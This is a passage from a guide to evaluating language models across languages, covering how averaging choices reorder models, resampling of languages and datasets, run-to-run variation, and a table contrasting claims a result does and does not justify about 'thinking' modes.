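The type of average can also decide which model ranks higher. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) tested four models on questions in 12 languages and simulated repeats of the experiment. Two of the models, Clarus-7B and Gemma 2 9B, were closely matched. With the ordinary mean, one of them ranked ahead in 75.5% of the repeats. With the geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores, the order reversed in 94.9%.

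The standard deviation of scores was 5 to 12 points between languages, depending on the model, but averaged about 1 point between repeats in one language. An interval that treats the tested languages as fixed applies only to those languages. To support a claim about low-resource languages in general, an evaluator has to resample the languages as well as the items. In a separate test of finding names in text, Sälevä and colleagues compared two versions of the model Glot500. The better version's lead was 4.0 standard errors across all 61 datasets, but only 1.35 when they drew ten datasets at random.

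### Claims about reasoning models in general

Testing more items makes the result for one model more precise but provides no information about other models, so a general claim needs results from several model families. Five sizes of Qwen3 count as one family because they share a developer and much of their training.

Even five families is a small sample. If thinking were equally likely to help or harm each one, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The report should list the size of the effect for each family, which is more informative than a count of how many improved or got worse.

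Comparisons of separately trained models also have to account for random variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated from the spread of their three Greek runs that detecting a 6.3-point difference between two training methods would take about 11 runs of each. Detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each, and few evaluators can do that many.

### Wording that a result does and does not justify

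One sentence can give readers most of what they need: "When asked for one form of each of 500 Icelandic nouns, Model X 8B gave invalid forms for 24% with thinking on and 20% with it off (difference 4 points, 95% interval 1 to 7, McNemar's p = 0.01, one run per mode)."

To claim from a non-significant result that thinking makes no difference, an evaluator has to decide before the test how small an effect would be negligible, then show that the interval lies within those limits. If the limit were 2 points either way, the English interval of −1 to 3 wouldn't support the claim, because it extends past 2.

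| Result | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| One model's invalid forms rise by 4 points in Icelandic with thinking on | "Thinking raised this model's rate of invalid forms on this test." | "Reasoning models hallucinate more in low-resource languages." |
| A significant rise in Icelandic, none in English, and an interval for D of −0.6 to 6.6 | "We can't tell whether the effect is larger in Icelandic." | "Thinking harms Icelandic but not English." |
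| An interval of −1 to 3 points in English | "The test doesn't rule out a rise of up to 3 points." | "Thinking has no effect in English." |
| p = 0.01 in one of ten languages, with no main test named in advance | "One language showed a possible effect that needs a new test." | "Thinking causes invalid forms in that language." |
| A reasoning model makes fewer errors than an unrelated standard model | "Model A made fewer errors than Model B." | "Model A made fewer errors because it reasons." |
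| A model makes fewer errors but abstains on half the items | "It gave fewer wrong answers and left half the items unanswered." | "It is more accurate." |
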